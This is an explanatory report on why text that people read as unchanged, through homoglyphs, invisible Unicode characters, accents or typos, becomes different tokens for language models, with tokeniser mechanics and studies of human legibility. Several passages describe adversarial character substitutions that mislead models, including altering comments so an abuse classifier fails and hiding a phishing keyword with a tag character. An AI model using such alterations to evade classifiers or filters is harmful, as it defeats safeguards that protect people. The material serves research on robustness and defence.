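# Text that people can read and tokenisers cannot: how the gap arises, how it is measured and what closes it

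## How people and language models take in written text

Computers store written text as numbers and draw a shape on the screen for most of them. People read the shapes and use the surrounding words to get past small flaws. Language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next, work from the numbers. The numbers and the shapes usually change together, but the numbers can change while the shapes stay the same, or close enough that a reader still sees the same word. Here is the word "bank" in four forms.

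| On the screen | What differs | Characters | Bytes in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | nothing | 4 | 62 61 6E 6B |
| bаnk | the second letter is Cyrillic | 4 | 62 D0 B0 6E 6B |
| bánk | the second letter has an accent | 4 | 62 C3 A1 6E 6B |
| b​ank | a zero-width space follows the "b" | 5 | 62 E2 80 8B 61 6E 6B |

A reader sees one word, in one case with a stray accent. The computer holds four strings, no two of them equal.

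### Characters, code points and glyphs

The numbers come from Unicode, the standard for encoding text in the world's writing systems. The Unicode Standard's *General Structure* explains that the design depends on distinguishing characters from glyphs, which people blur when they talk about "letters". A character is an abstract unit of writing, such as "Latin small letter a". A glyph is the shape that a font draws for it. Font makers choose the glyphs, which are outside the standard. Each character has a number, its code point, which people write after "U+" in hexadecimal (base 16, with the digits 0 to 9 and A to F). Latin "a" is U+0061, or 97 in decimal. There is room for 1,114,112 code points.

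One character can have several glyphs. The Cyrillic letter "п", for example, has one customary italic shape in Russia and another in Serbia. Different characters can also look alike: Latin "o", Cyrillic "о" and Greek omicron are similar in most fonts but have separate code points. Unicode's designers avoid duplicates within a script, meaning a set of letters that people use together, but they do not merge letters across scripts. This is partly because older encodings kept such letters apart, and text has to convert from those encodings and back without loss. Merging would also break conversion to lowercase. Three characters share the shape of a capital D with a bar through it, and each has a different lowercase form, so a program could not determine which one to produce from a single merged capital.

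*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term homoglyphs for distinct characters with the same or nearly the same glyph. Homoglyphs are permanent in digital text because Unicode's stability rules forbid renumbering or removing a character once it has a code point.

The accented letter "Ü" can be stored as the single code point U+00DC, or as a plain "U" followed by a combining mark that is displayed above it. The standard treats the two as equivalent, but they are stored as different sequences. Some code points are invisible, including format characters, which affect the characters around them, for instance by setting the display order where Hebrew and English share a line. The zero-width space in "bank" is a format character.

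### From code points to bytes

Files and messages consist of bytes, units of eight binary digits. UTF-8 is the most common scheme for turning code points into bytes. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) specifies the rule. Code points up to U+007F take one byte. These are the 128 characters of ASCII, the old American set that covers unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. Code points from U+0080 to U+07FF take two bytes, and higher ones take three or four. Each length has a fixed pattern, in which the x's below stand for the binary digits of the code point.

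| Step | Latin "a" | Cyrillic "а" |
|---|---|---|
| Code point | U+0061 | U+0430 |
| The same number in binary | 1100001 | 10000110000 |
| Pattern for that range | 0xxxxxxx | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx |
| Pattern with the gaps filled | 01100001 | 11010000 10110000 |
| Bytes in hexadecimal | 61 | D0 B0 |

The two letters have no byte in common. UTF-8 reserves the byte values 00 to 7F for ASCII, so a character from outside ASCII never shares a byte with an English letter, and the bytes don't encode how alike the two look.

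### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

Most language models receive text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own number. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these pieces. A few models take in bytes one at a time instead.

The pieces are usually words and parts of words, for a reason that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, explain. Translation models of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and no entry for anything else, so new names and compounds defeated them. Single letters would cover every word, at the price of much longer sequences, which cost more computation and put related words further apart. Sennrich and colleagues settled on a compromise and adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994, to find the pieces.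 The procedure is short:

1. Write every word in a training text as a row of single characters.
2. Count each pair of neighbouring symbols, weighting each word by how often it occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it appears.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of merges.

Their toy corpus has four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The starting vocabulary is the ten letters that occur in them. Without the end-of-word marker that Sennrich and colleagues also use, the first four merges go like this:

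| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 (6 in "newest", 3 in "widest") | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 (5 in "low", 2 in "lower") | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |

When pairs tie, the program takes the one it counted first. Each merge also changes the counts for the next. The pair w + e starts with a count of 8, ahead of l + o, but the first merge absorbs the second "e" of "newest", which leaves w + e with only the 2 cases in "lower".

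The vocabulary now has fourteen entries, the ten letters and four merged pieces. To tokenise "lowest", which is not in the corpus, the tokeniser splits it into l, o, w, e, s, t and applies the merges in the order it learned them. This produces two tokens, "low" and "est", which happen to be the parts an English speaker would pick out. "Slower" is split less naturally, into s, low, e, r.

BPE uses no information about grammar or meaning, so the neat split of "lowest" is a by-product of frequency. Common strings become single tokens and rare ones stay in fragments, so one unusual letter can split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. What counts as common depends on the training text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the typo "teh", which is more likely to have its own token if the tokeniser was trained on web pages than if it was trained on carefully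 edited prose. Most tokenisers also split text at spaces before counting, so even a pair of words as common as "New York" cannot become one token.

A character that never occurred in the training text is harder to handle. The toy vocabulary has neither a Latin nor a Cyrillic "a", so it could not encode "bank" in any form. Many tokenisers now solve this with byte fallback, in which the vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes and an unknown character becomes a short run of byte tokens. Others replace it with a single "unknown" token, which discards the character's identity.

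WordPiece and Unigram are also widely used. WordPiece builds its vocabulary by merging, as BPE does, but it picks the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text, whereas BPE picks the most frequent pair. Unigram, which Kudo (2018) introduced in *Subword Regularization*, starts from a large vocabulary and repeatedly discards the pieces whose removal least reduces that likelihood. Altıntaş and colleagues compared fourteen existing tokenisers. They list nine as BPE, two as Unigram and one as WordPiece. Of the other two, one works on raw bytes and one uses its own method. The vocabularies range from 259 entries for the byte tokeniser to about 256,000.

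### From tokens to vectors

The token's number is only its place in the vocabulary list. The model uses it to look up a row in a table, and the row holds a vector, a list of numerical values learned during training. All later computation starts from these vectors and does not use the letters.

Kudo shows that the numbers a model receives preserve little of the spelling. The same vocabulary can split "Hello World" into "Hell", "o" and "world", numbered 13586, 137 and 255, or into "H", "ello" and "world", numbered 320, 7363 and 255. A person would see the same text both times, but Kudo points out that these are completely different inputs to a translation model.

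In normal use, a tokeniser always splits a given string the same way, and this split is called the canonical tokenisation. Any other sequence of tokens from the same vocabulary that spells the same string is a non-canonical tokenisation. In an example from *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026), the canonical form of "revolution" is a single token, but "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" also spell it, as do its ten separate letters. Standard training uses only the canonical form.

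A model therefore has to learn about spelling indirectly. If the tokeniser splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog". If "dogs" is a single token, its vector has no built-in tie to the vector for "dog", and the model has to learn the connection from the contexts in which the two tokens occur. Many tokenisers even have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front.

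Models can still learn a considerable amount about spelling indirectly. Steger and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models encoded information about the letters inside their tokens without direct access to them, and larger models generally did better. However, two strings that look alike to a person are not guaranteed to start from similar vectors in a model.

### Altered text and adversarial examples

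Altered text is text that people can still read after a person or a faulty process has changed its characters. The research covers five main kinds.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | a look-alike with another code point replaces a character | Cyrillic "х" for Latin "x" |
| Invisible characters | code points that draw nothing enter the text | "123" plus 97 invisible characters, 100 in all |
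| Accents and symbol substitutions | a letter gains a mark, or a similar-looking digit or symbol replaces it | "ĉ" for "c"; "w!k!p3d!4" for "wikipedia" |
| Typos and swapped letters | letters go missing, change or trade places | "teh" for "the" |
| Changed spacing | spaces vanish, or appear inside words | Turkish "gün sayısı" ("day count") as "günsayısı" |

The homoglyph and the invisible characters come from Boucher and colleagues. The accents and symbols come from *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019), a study of substitutions like those people use in internet slang and to disguise insults. The boundaries between the kinds are loose. For example, a homoglyph can come from the same alphabet as the letter it replaces. In July 2000, fraudsters imitated paypal.com by replacing the final "l" with a capital "I".

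Researchers disagree about how well hidden a change has to be. Boucher and colleagues call a change imperceptible if the text on the screen stays the same, or differs so subtly that an average reader with common fonts would miss it. Typos and most accents don't qualify. Eger and colleagues require only that a human observer still understand the original meaning, so a sentence with an accent on nearly every letter can qualify. Studies that use this looser standard need to test whether people can read the altered text, which needs little further proof under the stricter one.

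Both groups call their altered texts adversarial examples, a term researchers first used for images. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines these as inputs whose classification an attacker can change to a class of their choice, often with only a minimal alteration. An attacker can shift thousands of pixel values in an image by amounts too small to see, but a character in a text is either replaced or left alone. For text, NIST also requires the altered version to preserve the original meaning. A paraphrase would meet that definition, so a narrower one fits the changes in the table better. Under it, an adversarial example is a text altered in a way that changes the model's output but not what a person reads.

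Boucher and colleagues found that in 2021 Google Translate correctly translated "paypal" from English to Russian as "PayPal". When Cyrillic "а" replaced the Latin letter, it returned "папа", the Russian for "father".

The narrower definition also leaves out intent. A person with the wrong keyboard layout, or a scanner that misreads a page, can produce the same string as an attacker. But where the strings come from affects how to interpret a measurement. Boucher and colleagues used a program to search for the changes that most damaged a model's output, so their figures approach a worst case. Altıntaş and colleagues asked native speakers to write alterations that ordinary users might make, so their figures are closer to what happens by accident. In both cases, a fall in a model's accuracy has to be paired with evidence that people can still read the text, because a change that makes it unreadable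 to them as well has merely made the text hard to read.

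## Why text that looks the same can become different tokens

The tokeniser determines whether an altered character reaches a language model, and in what form. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, divides the work into four steps. A normaliser rewrites the raw text, a pre-tokeniser splits it into word-like pieces, a subword algorithm such as BPE divides each piece into numbered tokens, and a post-processor adds any special markers the model requires. The model then looks up a vector for each number. The normaliser can remove an alteration. If it doesn't, the later steps may turn the altered text into an "unknown" token, a run of raw bytes or a few rare fragments.

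### An altered word at each step

Hugging Face's *Components* describes normalisers as optional, and ten of the fourteen tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared apply no Unicode normalisation. In those ten, "é" as a single code point and "é" as an "e" with a separate accent mark remain different strings, so the vocabulary can end up with two tokens that both display as "é". The tokenisers of Qwen 3 and Aya first combine the letter and the mark into a single code point. Hugging Face also lists a component that removes accents.

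Zero-width characters remain in the text in twelve of the fourteen tokenisers. The other two, which belong to the multilingual models mBERT and XGLM, remove them or replace them with standard equivalents. If the normaliser deletes an invisible character, the rest of the pipeline runs as it would on clean text. But normalisation does not correct homoglyphs or typos. Unicode's rules keep Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it is a different letter from Latin "a", and a typo consists of ordinary letters in the wrong places.

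The pre-tokeniser splits text at points that no token can cross. Its rules match patterns of character classes, such as letters, digits and spaces. *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a version of OpenAI's tokeniser in the programming language Rust, lists the rules for several model families. The slashes below show where these rules split three altered words.

| Rules | "funding" with an invisible tag character after "fund" | "bánk" with a separate accent mark | "bаnk" with Cyrillic "а" |
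|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | fund / [tag] / ing | ba / [accent] / nk | no cut |
| GPT-4 and Llama 3 | fund / [tag]ing | ba / [accent]nk | no cut |
| GPT-4o | fund / [tag]ing | no cut | no cut |
| DeepSeek V3 | fund / [tag]ing | no cut | no cut |

Every rule cuts after "fund" because the tag character is a Unicode format character, which ends the run of letters. The GPT-2 rule isolates the tag character, while the newer rules attach it to the next run, which can start with a single non-letter. The accent mark splits "bánk" under the GPT-4 rule, which accepts only letters inside a run, but not under the GPT-4o and DeepSeek rules, which also accept combining marks. Qwen 3 has the same rule for letters as GPT-4, but its normaliser first combines the "a" and its accent into one letter, so the word stays whole. The Cyrillic "а" doesn't cause a split because the patterns accept letters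 from any script. Typos don't cause one either, unless they add a space, because they are also made of letters.

Next comes the subword algorithm. The toy vocabulary that Kudo's predecessors Sennrich and colleagues used to explain BPE has the merges "es", "est", "lo" and "low". With the 256 byte tokens added as a fallback and no normaliser, it divides "lowest" and four altered versions like this:

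| Version of "lowest" | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | low, est | 2 |
| Cyrillic "о" for Latin "o" | l, D0, BE, w, est | 5 |
| Zero-width space after "low" | low, E2, 80, 8B, est | 5 |
| Separate accent mark on the "o" | lo, CC, 81, w, est | 5 |
| Typo "lwoest" | l, w, o, est | 4 |

The Cyrillic letter prevents the merge of "l" and "o", and without "lo" the tokeniser can't build "low". The zero-width space falls where the word would have been divided anyway, so both of the usual tokens remain, with three bytes between them. The typo contains no unusual characters but still doubles the number of tokens. A large multilingual vocabulary would have a token for Cyrillic "о", which is common in Russian, so the first altered version would become four tokens with no raw bytes.

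Not every tokeniser can fall back on bytes. Eleven of the fourteen in the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues do, and ByT5 works in bytes from the start. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to treat input that the vocabulary cannot represent: fail, drop the offending part, or replace it. TokenMonster drops unknown characters. This repairs a word that contains an invisible character, but if the unknown character is a homoglyph, it deletes a letter that people can see. mBERT's tokeniser substitutes the "unknown" token, as does Hugging Face's tokeniser for the related model BERT.

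Byte tokens preserve a character's identity, but a single token may hold only part of the character. Firestone and colleagues show that GPT-4's tokeniser splits the Devanagari letter "अ" into one token for the bytes E0 A4 and another for the byte 85. E0 A4 does not stand for any character, and many other Devanagari letters begin with the same two bytes, so a model has to combine both tokens to identify the letter.

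In the last step, the model looks up a vector for each token, and training may have hardly adjusted the vector of a rare token. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes earlier studies of tokens that make models behave unpredictably. The vectors of these tokens lie close together because they were trained too little. An altered word is more likely than an ordinary word to contain such a token, though it will not always do so.

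### Why "funding" falls apart

A phishing campaign has broken up the word "funding" with U+E0020, one of Unicode's tag characters, which are normally invisible. If a tokeniser has "funding" as a single token, as is usual for a common English word, inserting the tag character after "fund" interrupts the sequence of bytes that the token would match.

| Text | Bytes |
|---|---|
| funding | 66 75 6E 64 69 6E 67 |
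| funding with U+E0020 after "fund" | 66 75 6E 64 F3 A0 80 A0 69 6E 67 |

*How Hard Is Tokenisation?* (2026) writes a merge rule as (x, y) ↦ xy, where token x must come directly before token y. The tokeniser applies each rule from left to right as many times as possible and never merges tokens from different inputs.

Suppose the rule that completes the word is (fund, ing) ↦ funding. In the altered text, the byte after "fund" is F3, so the rule does not apply. No other rule can remove the bytes in between, because merging only joins tokens. A token that covered both halves would also have to contain the four bytes of the tag character, and the vocabulary would include such a token only if this exact sequence had been frequent in the tokeniser's training text. Even then, the pre-tokeniser's cut after "fund" would block the merge, because the tokeniser processes each piece separately.

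The tokeniser usually produces "fund", then one to four tokens for the tag character, then "ing", so one token becomes three to six. Unigram tokenisers have no merge rules, but they also have to split the word at the tag character. Kudo's method picks the split whose token probabilities have the highest product. Every split must consist of vocabulary entries, and no entry spans the tag character.

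The position of the character should matter as well. If it comes after "fund" in "funding", it leaves "fund" and "ing", which both appear in many other words in a model's training data, and "fund" is close in meaning to the whole word. Moving it to after "fundi" leaves "fundi" and "ng", which have little to do with money.

### Encoding, decoding and lost information

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, describe a tokeniser as a pair of mappings. The encoder τ turns a string into a sequence of tokens, and the decoder κ joins the text of the tokens back into a string. They require that decoding always recovers the input, a property they call exactness. For an encoder that always gives the same result for the same string, this means

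κ(τ(x)) = x for every string x.

Different token sequences can decode to the same string. Let E(x) be the set of all token sequences that decode to the string x. The encoder returns one of these, the canonical tokenisation τ(x), and the others are called non-canonical.

Firestone and colleagues prove that decoding two token sequences separately and joining the results gives the same string as decoding them together. Encoding lacks this property. For example, encoding "fund" and "ing" separately always leaves a token boundary between them, but encoding "funding" may not. The tag character has much the same effect as encoding the halves separately, except that it also adds tokens between them.

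Exactness also means that an altered word can never have the same token sequence as the clean one. Let x be "funding" and y the version with the tag character. If τ(x) and τ(y) were the same sequence, decoding it would have to give both x and y, which is impossible because they are different strings. The same holds for the non-canonical tokenisations, since κ maps each sequence to only one string. E(x) and E(y) therefore have no member in common.

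A tokeniser can therefore treat two look-alike strings as the same only by losing the ability to recover the exact input. BERT's normaliser, for example, deletes format characters, so the tokens decode to plain "funding" and don't show that the input contained anything else. An "unknown" token also loses the exact input, but less usefully, because it replaces characters that no reader would confuse with the same token.

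### Counting the tokenisations of a string

A short recurrence gives the size of E(x). Let N(j) be the number of ways to tokenise the first j characters, and set N(0) = 1. The last token in each split begins just after some earlier position i, so N(j) is the sum of N(i) over every i < j for which characters i + 1 to j form a token.

The word "revolution", an example from Steger and colleagues, has ten letters. If the vocabulary consists of all single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution", the count runs as follows:

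| j | Text so far | Tokens that can come last | N(j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | none | 1 |
| 1 | r | r | 1 |
| 2 | re | e, re | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 | rev | v | 2 |
| 4 | revo | o | 2 |
| 5 | revol | l, ol | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 6 to 9 | revolu to revolutio | u, t, i, o in turn | 4 each |
| 10 | revolution | n, ution, revolution | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |

A direct count also gives nine ways to tokenise "revolution". Each of "re", "ol" and "ution" can be one token or a row of single letters, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and the whole word can be a single token too.

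A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap can be either split or left intact. The string therefore has at most 2^(n−1) tokenisations, or 512 for "revolution". It reaches this limit only if every substring is a token. *PBoS* (2020), a study of word vectors, represents the possible splits as a graph. The positions in the word are points, each possible piece is an arrow from its start to its end, and every path from the first point to the last is one way to split the word.

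A program can use the graph to count the tokenisations of a long text, because it can add up the paths without listing them. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, report that Llama 2's vocabulary allows more than 10^267 tokenisations of their paper's abstract. They count 52 for the word "Tokens", although six letters allow at most 32, presumably because Llama 2's tokeniser puts a space marker in front of the word. Seven characters allow up to 64.

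### Changed strings and changed splits

Text that looks the same can become different tokens for two reasons. In a changed string, the characters differ but people still read the same word, as in "bаnk" with a Cyrillic letter or "funding" with a tag character. In a changed split, the model receives a non-canonical tokenisation of the same bytes, such as "fund" and "ing" where the tokeniser would have produced "funding".

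The encoder returns the same tokens every time it receives the same string, so a person who only types or pastes a complete text cannot change how a given string is split. Splitting it differently requires access to the tokens, or a program that cuts the text at an unusual point. Vieira and colleagues show how easily such a cut happens. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and it continued correctly with "one-eyed man is king". When they added a space at the end, it continued with "ills of the world are seen".

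GPT-2's tokeniser normally stores a space together with the word after it, so " one" is a single token. When the prompt already ended with the space as a separate token, the model would have had to continue with "one" without a space, which is a different token. This would have completed the proverb with the same text but a non-canonical split. The probability of the right word fell from 0.98 to 0.0000005.

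Altering a string often also changes how the tokeniser splits the rest of it. Removing the tag character's tokens from the altered "funding" leaves "fund" and "ing", a non-canonical tokenisation of the clean word. The model therefore receives an unfamiliar split and foreign tokens together. To measure the harm from the split alone, an experimenter has to present "fund" and "ing" without the tag character.

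Standard training data contain only canonical tokenisations, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, so a model is never trained on "fund" and "ing" as a spelling of "funding". An altered string, by contrast, has its own canonical tokenisation, which appears in training as often as the string does. The web contains many instances of "teh" where "the" belongs, and a model can learn from them that the two are equivalent. It has far fewer chances to learn this about "funding" with a tag character inside. On this reasoning, common typos should do less harm than rare invisible characters, even when both break a word into the same number of tokens.

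The probabilities that models assign to different splits partly fit this account. A model's probability for a string is the sum of its probabilities for all the token sequences in E(x). Geh and colleagues proved that computing this sum exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic problem, so they estimated it by sampling for longer texts. The canonical tokenisation usually accounted for nearly all of the sum, but there were exceptions. The tokeniser of Google's Gemma splits " tongueless" into " tong", "uel" and "ess". The model gives this split a share of 0.474 and gives " tongue" plus "less" 0.518, although standard training would never have presented the word that way. Gemma seems to have learned something about how pieces combine, beyond the splits used in its training. These shares measure how likely a model is to write a split, and a model may be able to read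 splits that it would almost never write.

An altered string produces a different token sequence, usually a longer one, unless some step discards the difference. The fragments depend on the tokeniser's rules and vocabulary, so the same altered text should trouble some models more than others. How much accuracy a model loses has to be measured, because the vectors are only the starting point of its computation, and later layers may combine "b", "а" and "nk" into something close to "bank". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that instruction-tuned models often cope even with splits that were entirely absent from their training, so a difference in tokens does not show that a model will misread the text.

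## Studies of how well people read altered text

Psychologists and computer scientists have both tested how well people read altered text. Psychologists have timed readers on misspelt words since at least the 1970s to learn how the mind recognises them. Computer scientists started later and asked readers to judge texts that a program had altered to mislead a model. The two groups used different measures, and how well people appear to read altered text depends heavily on the measure.

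### Jumbled and substituted letters

In September 2003 a paragraph of jumbled words spread across the internet. It claimed, citing research at Cambridge University, that the order of the letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in place. Matt Davis, who worked on language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research there and traced the idea to a 1976 thesis by Graham Rawlinson at the University of Nottingham. Rawlinson later wrote that jumbling the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding.

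Davis tested the claim by scrambling the inner letters of words in BBC news reports. Some of the results are hard to decipher, such as "magltheuansr" for "manslaughter", so the claim is wrong. The famous paragraph is easy to read for other reasons. Words of two or three letters cannot change under the rule, so most of the small grammatical words stay intact and preserve the sentence structure. Many of the swaps involve neighbouring letters, as in "porbelm", which is easier to read than "pborlem". The text is also predictable, so readers can guess much of what comes next.

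Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much swapping letters slows reading. Thirty students at the University of Durham read eighty sentences while a device tracked their eyes. In the altered sentences, neighbouring letters were swapped in every content word longer than four letters, about 40% of all words. The students read normal sentences at 255 words per minute. Their speed fell to 227 when the swap was inside the word, 189 at the end and 163 at the beginning.

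Replacing letters slows reading much more than swapping them, according to a 1975 experiment that Rayner and colleagues cite. The table gives reading time as a multiple of the time for normal text. The figures for swaps come from the speeds above. The columns are only roughly comparable because the experiments were three decades apart.

| Position of the change | Letters swapped | Similar-looking letters substituted | Dissimilar letters substituted |
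|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the word | 1.12 (probelm) | 2 (pncblem) | 3 (prkylem) |
| End | 1.35 (problme) | 2 (problnc) | 3 (problky) |
| Beginning | 1.56 (rpoblem) | 2.5 (qroblem) | 4 (fyoblem) |

Letter order therefore does matter, especially at the start of a word. Mixing letters across the parts of a compound word also makes it harder to read than mixing them within one part, so "susnhine" is harder than "sunhsine". But a person who takes 50% longer to read a sentence has still read it, so comprehension is a better guide than reading speed to whether a gap exists. The Durham students answered questions about the jumbled sentences with high accuracy, although half of them reported a few words they did not understand. In the 1975 experiment, comprehension fell with every kind of substitution except replacing letters inside a word with similar-looking ones.

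### Digits, symbols and accents

The substitutes in that experiment were ordinary letters, which can suggest the wrong word. Digits and symbols that resemble letters seem to hinder reading much less. *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras, 2008) tested this with masked priming. A string such as "M4T3R14L" appeared for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice it. An intact word then replaced it, and participants pressed a button to say whether the replacement was a real word. People respond faster if the hidden string has already brought the word to mind.

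In the second of two experiments, the 24 Spanish students took 558 milliseconds on average to respond to a word when the hidden string was the word itself. They took 563 milliseconds when digits replaced similar-looking letters in the string, 556 when symbols did, and 607 when unrelated letters did, as in "MOTURUOL". The small differences between the first three averages could easily be chance. None of the students knew this style of spelling beforehand. The result suggests that the eye and brain treat a "4" as an "A" at a very early stage. However, the students responded only to intact words, so the experiment did not measure how well people read a sentence full of digits.

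*Eye movements when reading words with $YMβOL$ and NUM83R5* (2009) reports on how people read sentences in which digits or symbols replaced some letters, as in "SECRE74RY". Digits slowed readers more than symbols did, especially at the beginning of a word.

Accents hinder readers even less. Duñabeitia, Perea and Labusch (2023), in *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš*, showed 44 Spanish speakers five-letter words for three quarters of a second, some of them with marks on at least three letters, such as "ãmîgô" for "amigo". The participants then chose which of two letters had been in the word. They took 690 milliseconds for plain words and 688 for marked ones, and their accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.7%. It fell by about as much for invented words, so Duñabeitia and colleagues concluded that people recognise marked letters without using their knowledge of the whole word. Finding one letter is easier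 than reading a sentence, but the result still contrasts with the behaviour of tokenisers, some of which split a word at a single accent mark.

### LEGIT and judgements of legibility

These experiments used a few hand-picked kinds of alteration. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) covered a much wider range. Its dataset, LEGIT (from "legibility tests"), contains 21,660 pairs of altered words. A program made each altered word by taking one of 7,600 common English words and replacing a random share of its letters. It chose the replacements from about 12,000 Unicode characters in over 100 scripts, by how closely their images resembled the original letter.

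Seth and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, two altered versions of the same word side by side, without the original. The workers said whether the first was more legible, the second was more legible, both were equally legible, or neither was legible. The researchers ran three rounds and made the pairs harder to tell apart each time. Three workers judged each pair in the test set. All three agreed on 49.1% of the pairs and two agreed on another 43.6%, and the researchers dropped the rest.

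The researchers also excluded 686 workers who failed a first quality check, many of whom seemed to be submitting spam, and kept 150. The checks compared workers' answers with the researchers' own and excluded anyone who matched fewer than 70% of them. Some such filter was clearly necessary, but it partly selected for workers who saw the words as the researchers did.

Seth and colleagues then trained models to predict the judgements. The best was based on TrOCR, a model built to read text in images. It received a picture of the altered word next to the original and produced a score s. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns scores into probabilities:

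P(the word is legible) = σ(s)

P(the first word is more legible than the second) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

If two versions score 2 and 0.5, for example, the model gives the first an 88% chance of being legible and the second a 62% chance, and it gives an 82% chance that people prefer the first. Training fitted the scores to both kinds of judgement at once.

| Model | What it uses | Legible or not (F1) | More legible of two (accuracy) |
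|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | share of letters replaced and rank of the replacements by similarity | 0.665 | 0.744 |
| ByT5-small | bytes of the text | 0.890 | 0.762 |
| TrOCR, trained on both tasks | image of the text | 0.905 | 0.858 |

F1 combines precision, the share of words a model labels legible that really are, with recall, the share of legible words it finds. An F1 of 0.905 is less impressive than it looks, because labelling every word legible would score about 0.82. That estimate assumes that about 70% of the test words were legible, as the trained models' accuracy, precision and recall imply. The best model reached 0.960 on words where all three workers agreed, but only 0.726 when Seth and colleagues left out the lightly altered words, which are the easiest. Even so, the logistic regression's low scores on LEGIT show that counting changed characters is a poor guide to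 legibility, although many researchers assume that a text stays legible if they change only one or two. The byte model's result is more surprising, since it is given no information about the shapes of letters. It has presumably learned from web text that some characters stand in for others.

To test how legible alterations affect other models, Seth and colleagues also altered 2,000 comments and gave them to Detoxify, a BERT-based classifier of abusive language. When only a small share of the letters changed, LEGIT's alterations impaired Detoxify's performance more than those of VIPER, the earlier method of Eger and colleagues. VIPER's accents did almost no harm because BERT's tokeniser removes most of them, turning "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you". The TrOCR model, not people, checked that the altered comments were legible. In the LEGIT test set, about 9% of the words that the model classified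 as legible were not.

A second test used 1,000 altered words that workers had marked as legible. GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, was asked to recover the original words. It did worse on these than on VIPER's versions of the same words, even though those versions are not guaranteed to be legible.

### Preserved meaning and suspicion

A reader may decipher every word of an altered text and still take it to mean something other than the original, or suspect that someone has tampered with it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about both problems in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* The results show how often either problem occurs in texts that count as successful attacks. They do not show how well people read altered characters, because all nine attack methods in the survey replace whole words, usually with words of similar meaning. Dyrmishi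 and colleagues left out attacks on characters because people notice them easily and spelling checkers can undo them. Those reasons apply to most typos, but not to the invisible characters that Boucher and colleagues used.

The texts were reviews of films and services, and each altered review had made a classifier mistake positive for negative or the reverse. Each participant first read five altered and five original reviews, one at a time. For each review, they labelled it positive or negative, rated its clarity and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

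| Participants' answers | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 88.78% | 71.86% |
| "Computer-altered" | 21.43% | 60.33% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Participants mislabelled 28% of the altered texts, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks added about 17 percentage points. For two of the attack methods, people chose the right label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance, while for the best four they did about as well as on the originals. Depending on the method, participants suspected that between 46.5% and 68.5% of the texts had been altered, and unclear meaning was a stronger sign to them than bad grammar.

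*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) included a character-level method that swaps, deletes, adds or mistypes letters in up to half of a text's words, as in "gaced" for "graced". Online workers rated film reviews from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer had altered it). The share of texts counted as suspicious depends on which rating the researcher uses as the cutoff.

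| Ratings that count as suspicion | Original texts | Texts with typos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 17% | 30% | 13 points |
| 2 to 5 | 61% | 76% | 15 points |

Tonni and colleagues point out that the second cutoff brings their overall figure closer to the 60% of Dyrmishi and colleagues. But with that cutoff, 61% of the unaltered reviews also count as suspicious, compared with 21% in the earlier survey. The difference between altered and original texts is more informative and hardly depends on the cutoff. Typos made people only a little more suspicious, perhaps because people make so many of them.

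Workers often disagreed. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same rating to only 43.

### How the choice of measure changes the gap

These studies and the earlier work on VIPER measured four different things.

| Measure | What readers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | write out the original text | a harmless slip counts as a failure |
| Legibility rating | say whether they can read the text | a confident misreading counts as a success |
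| Preserved meaning | label the text or answer questions about it | readers can succeed by using the unaltered words |
| Noticing the change | say whether the text looks altered | a text that people read perfectly can fail |

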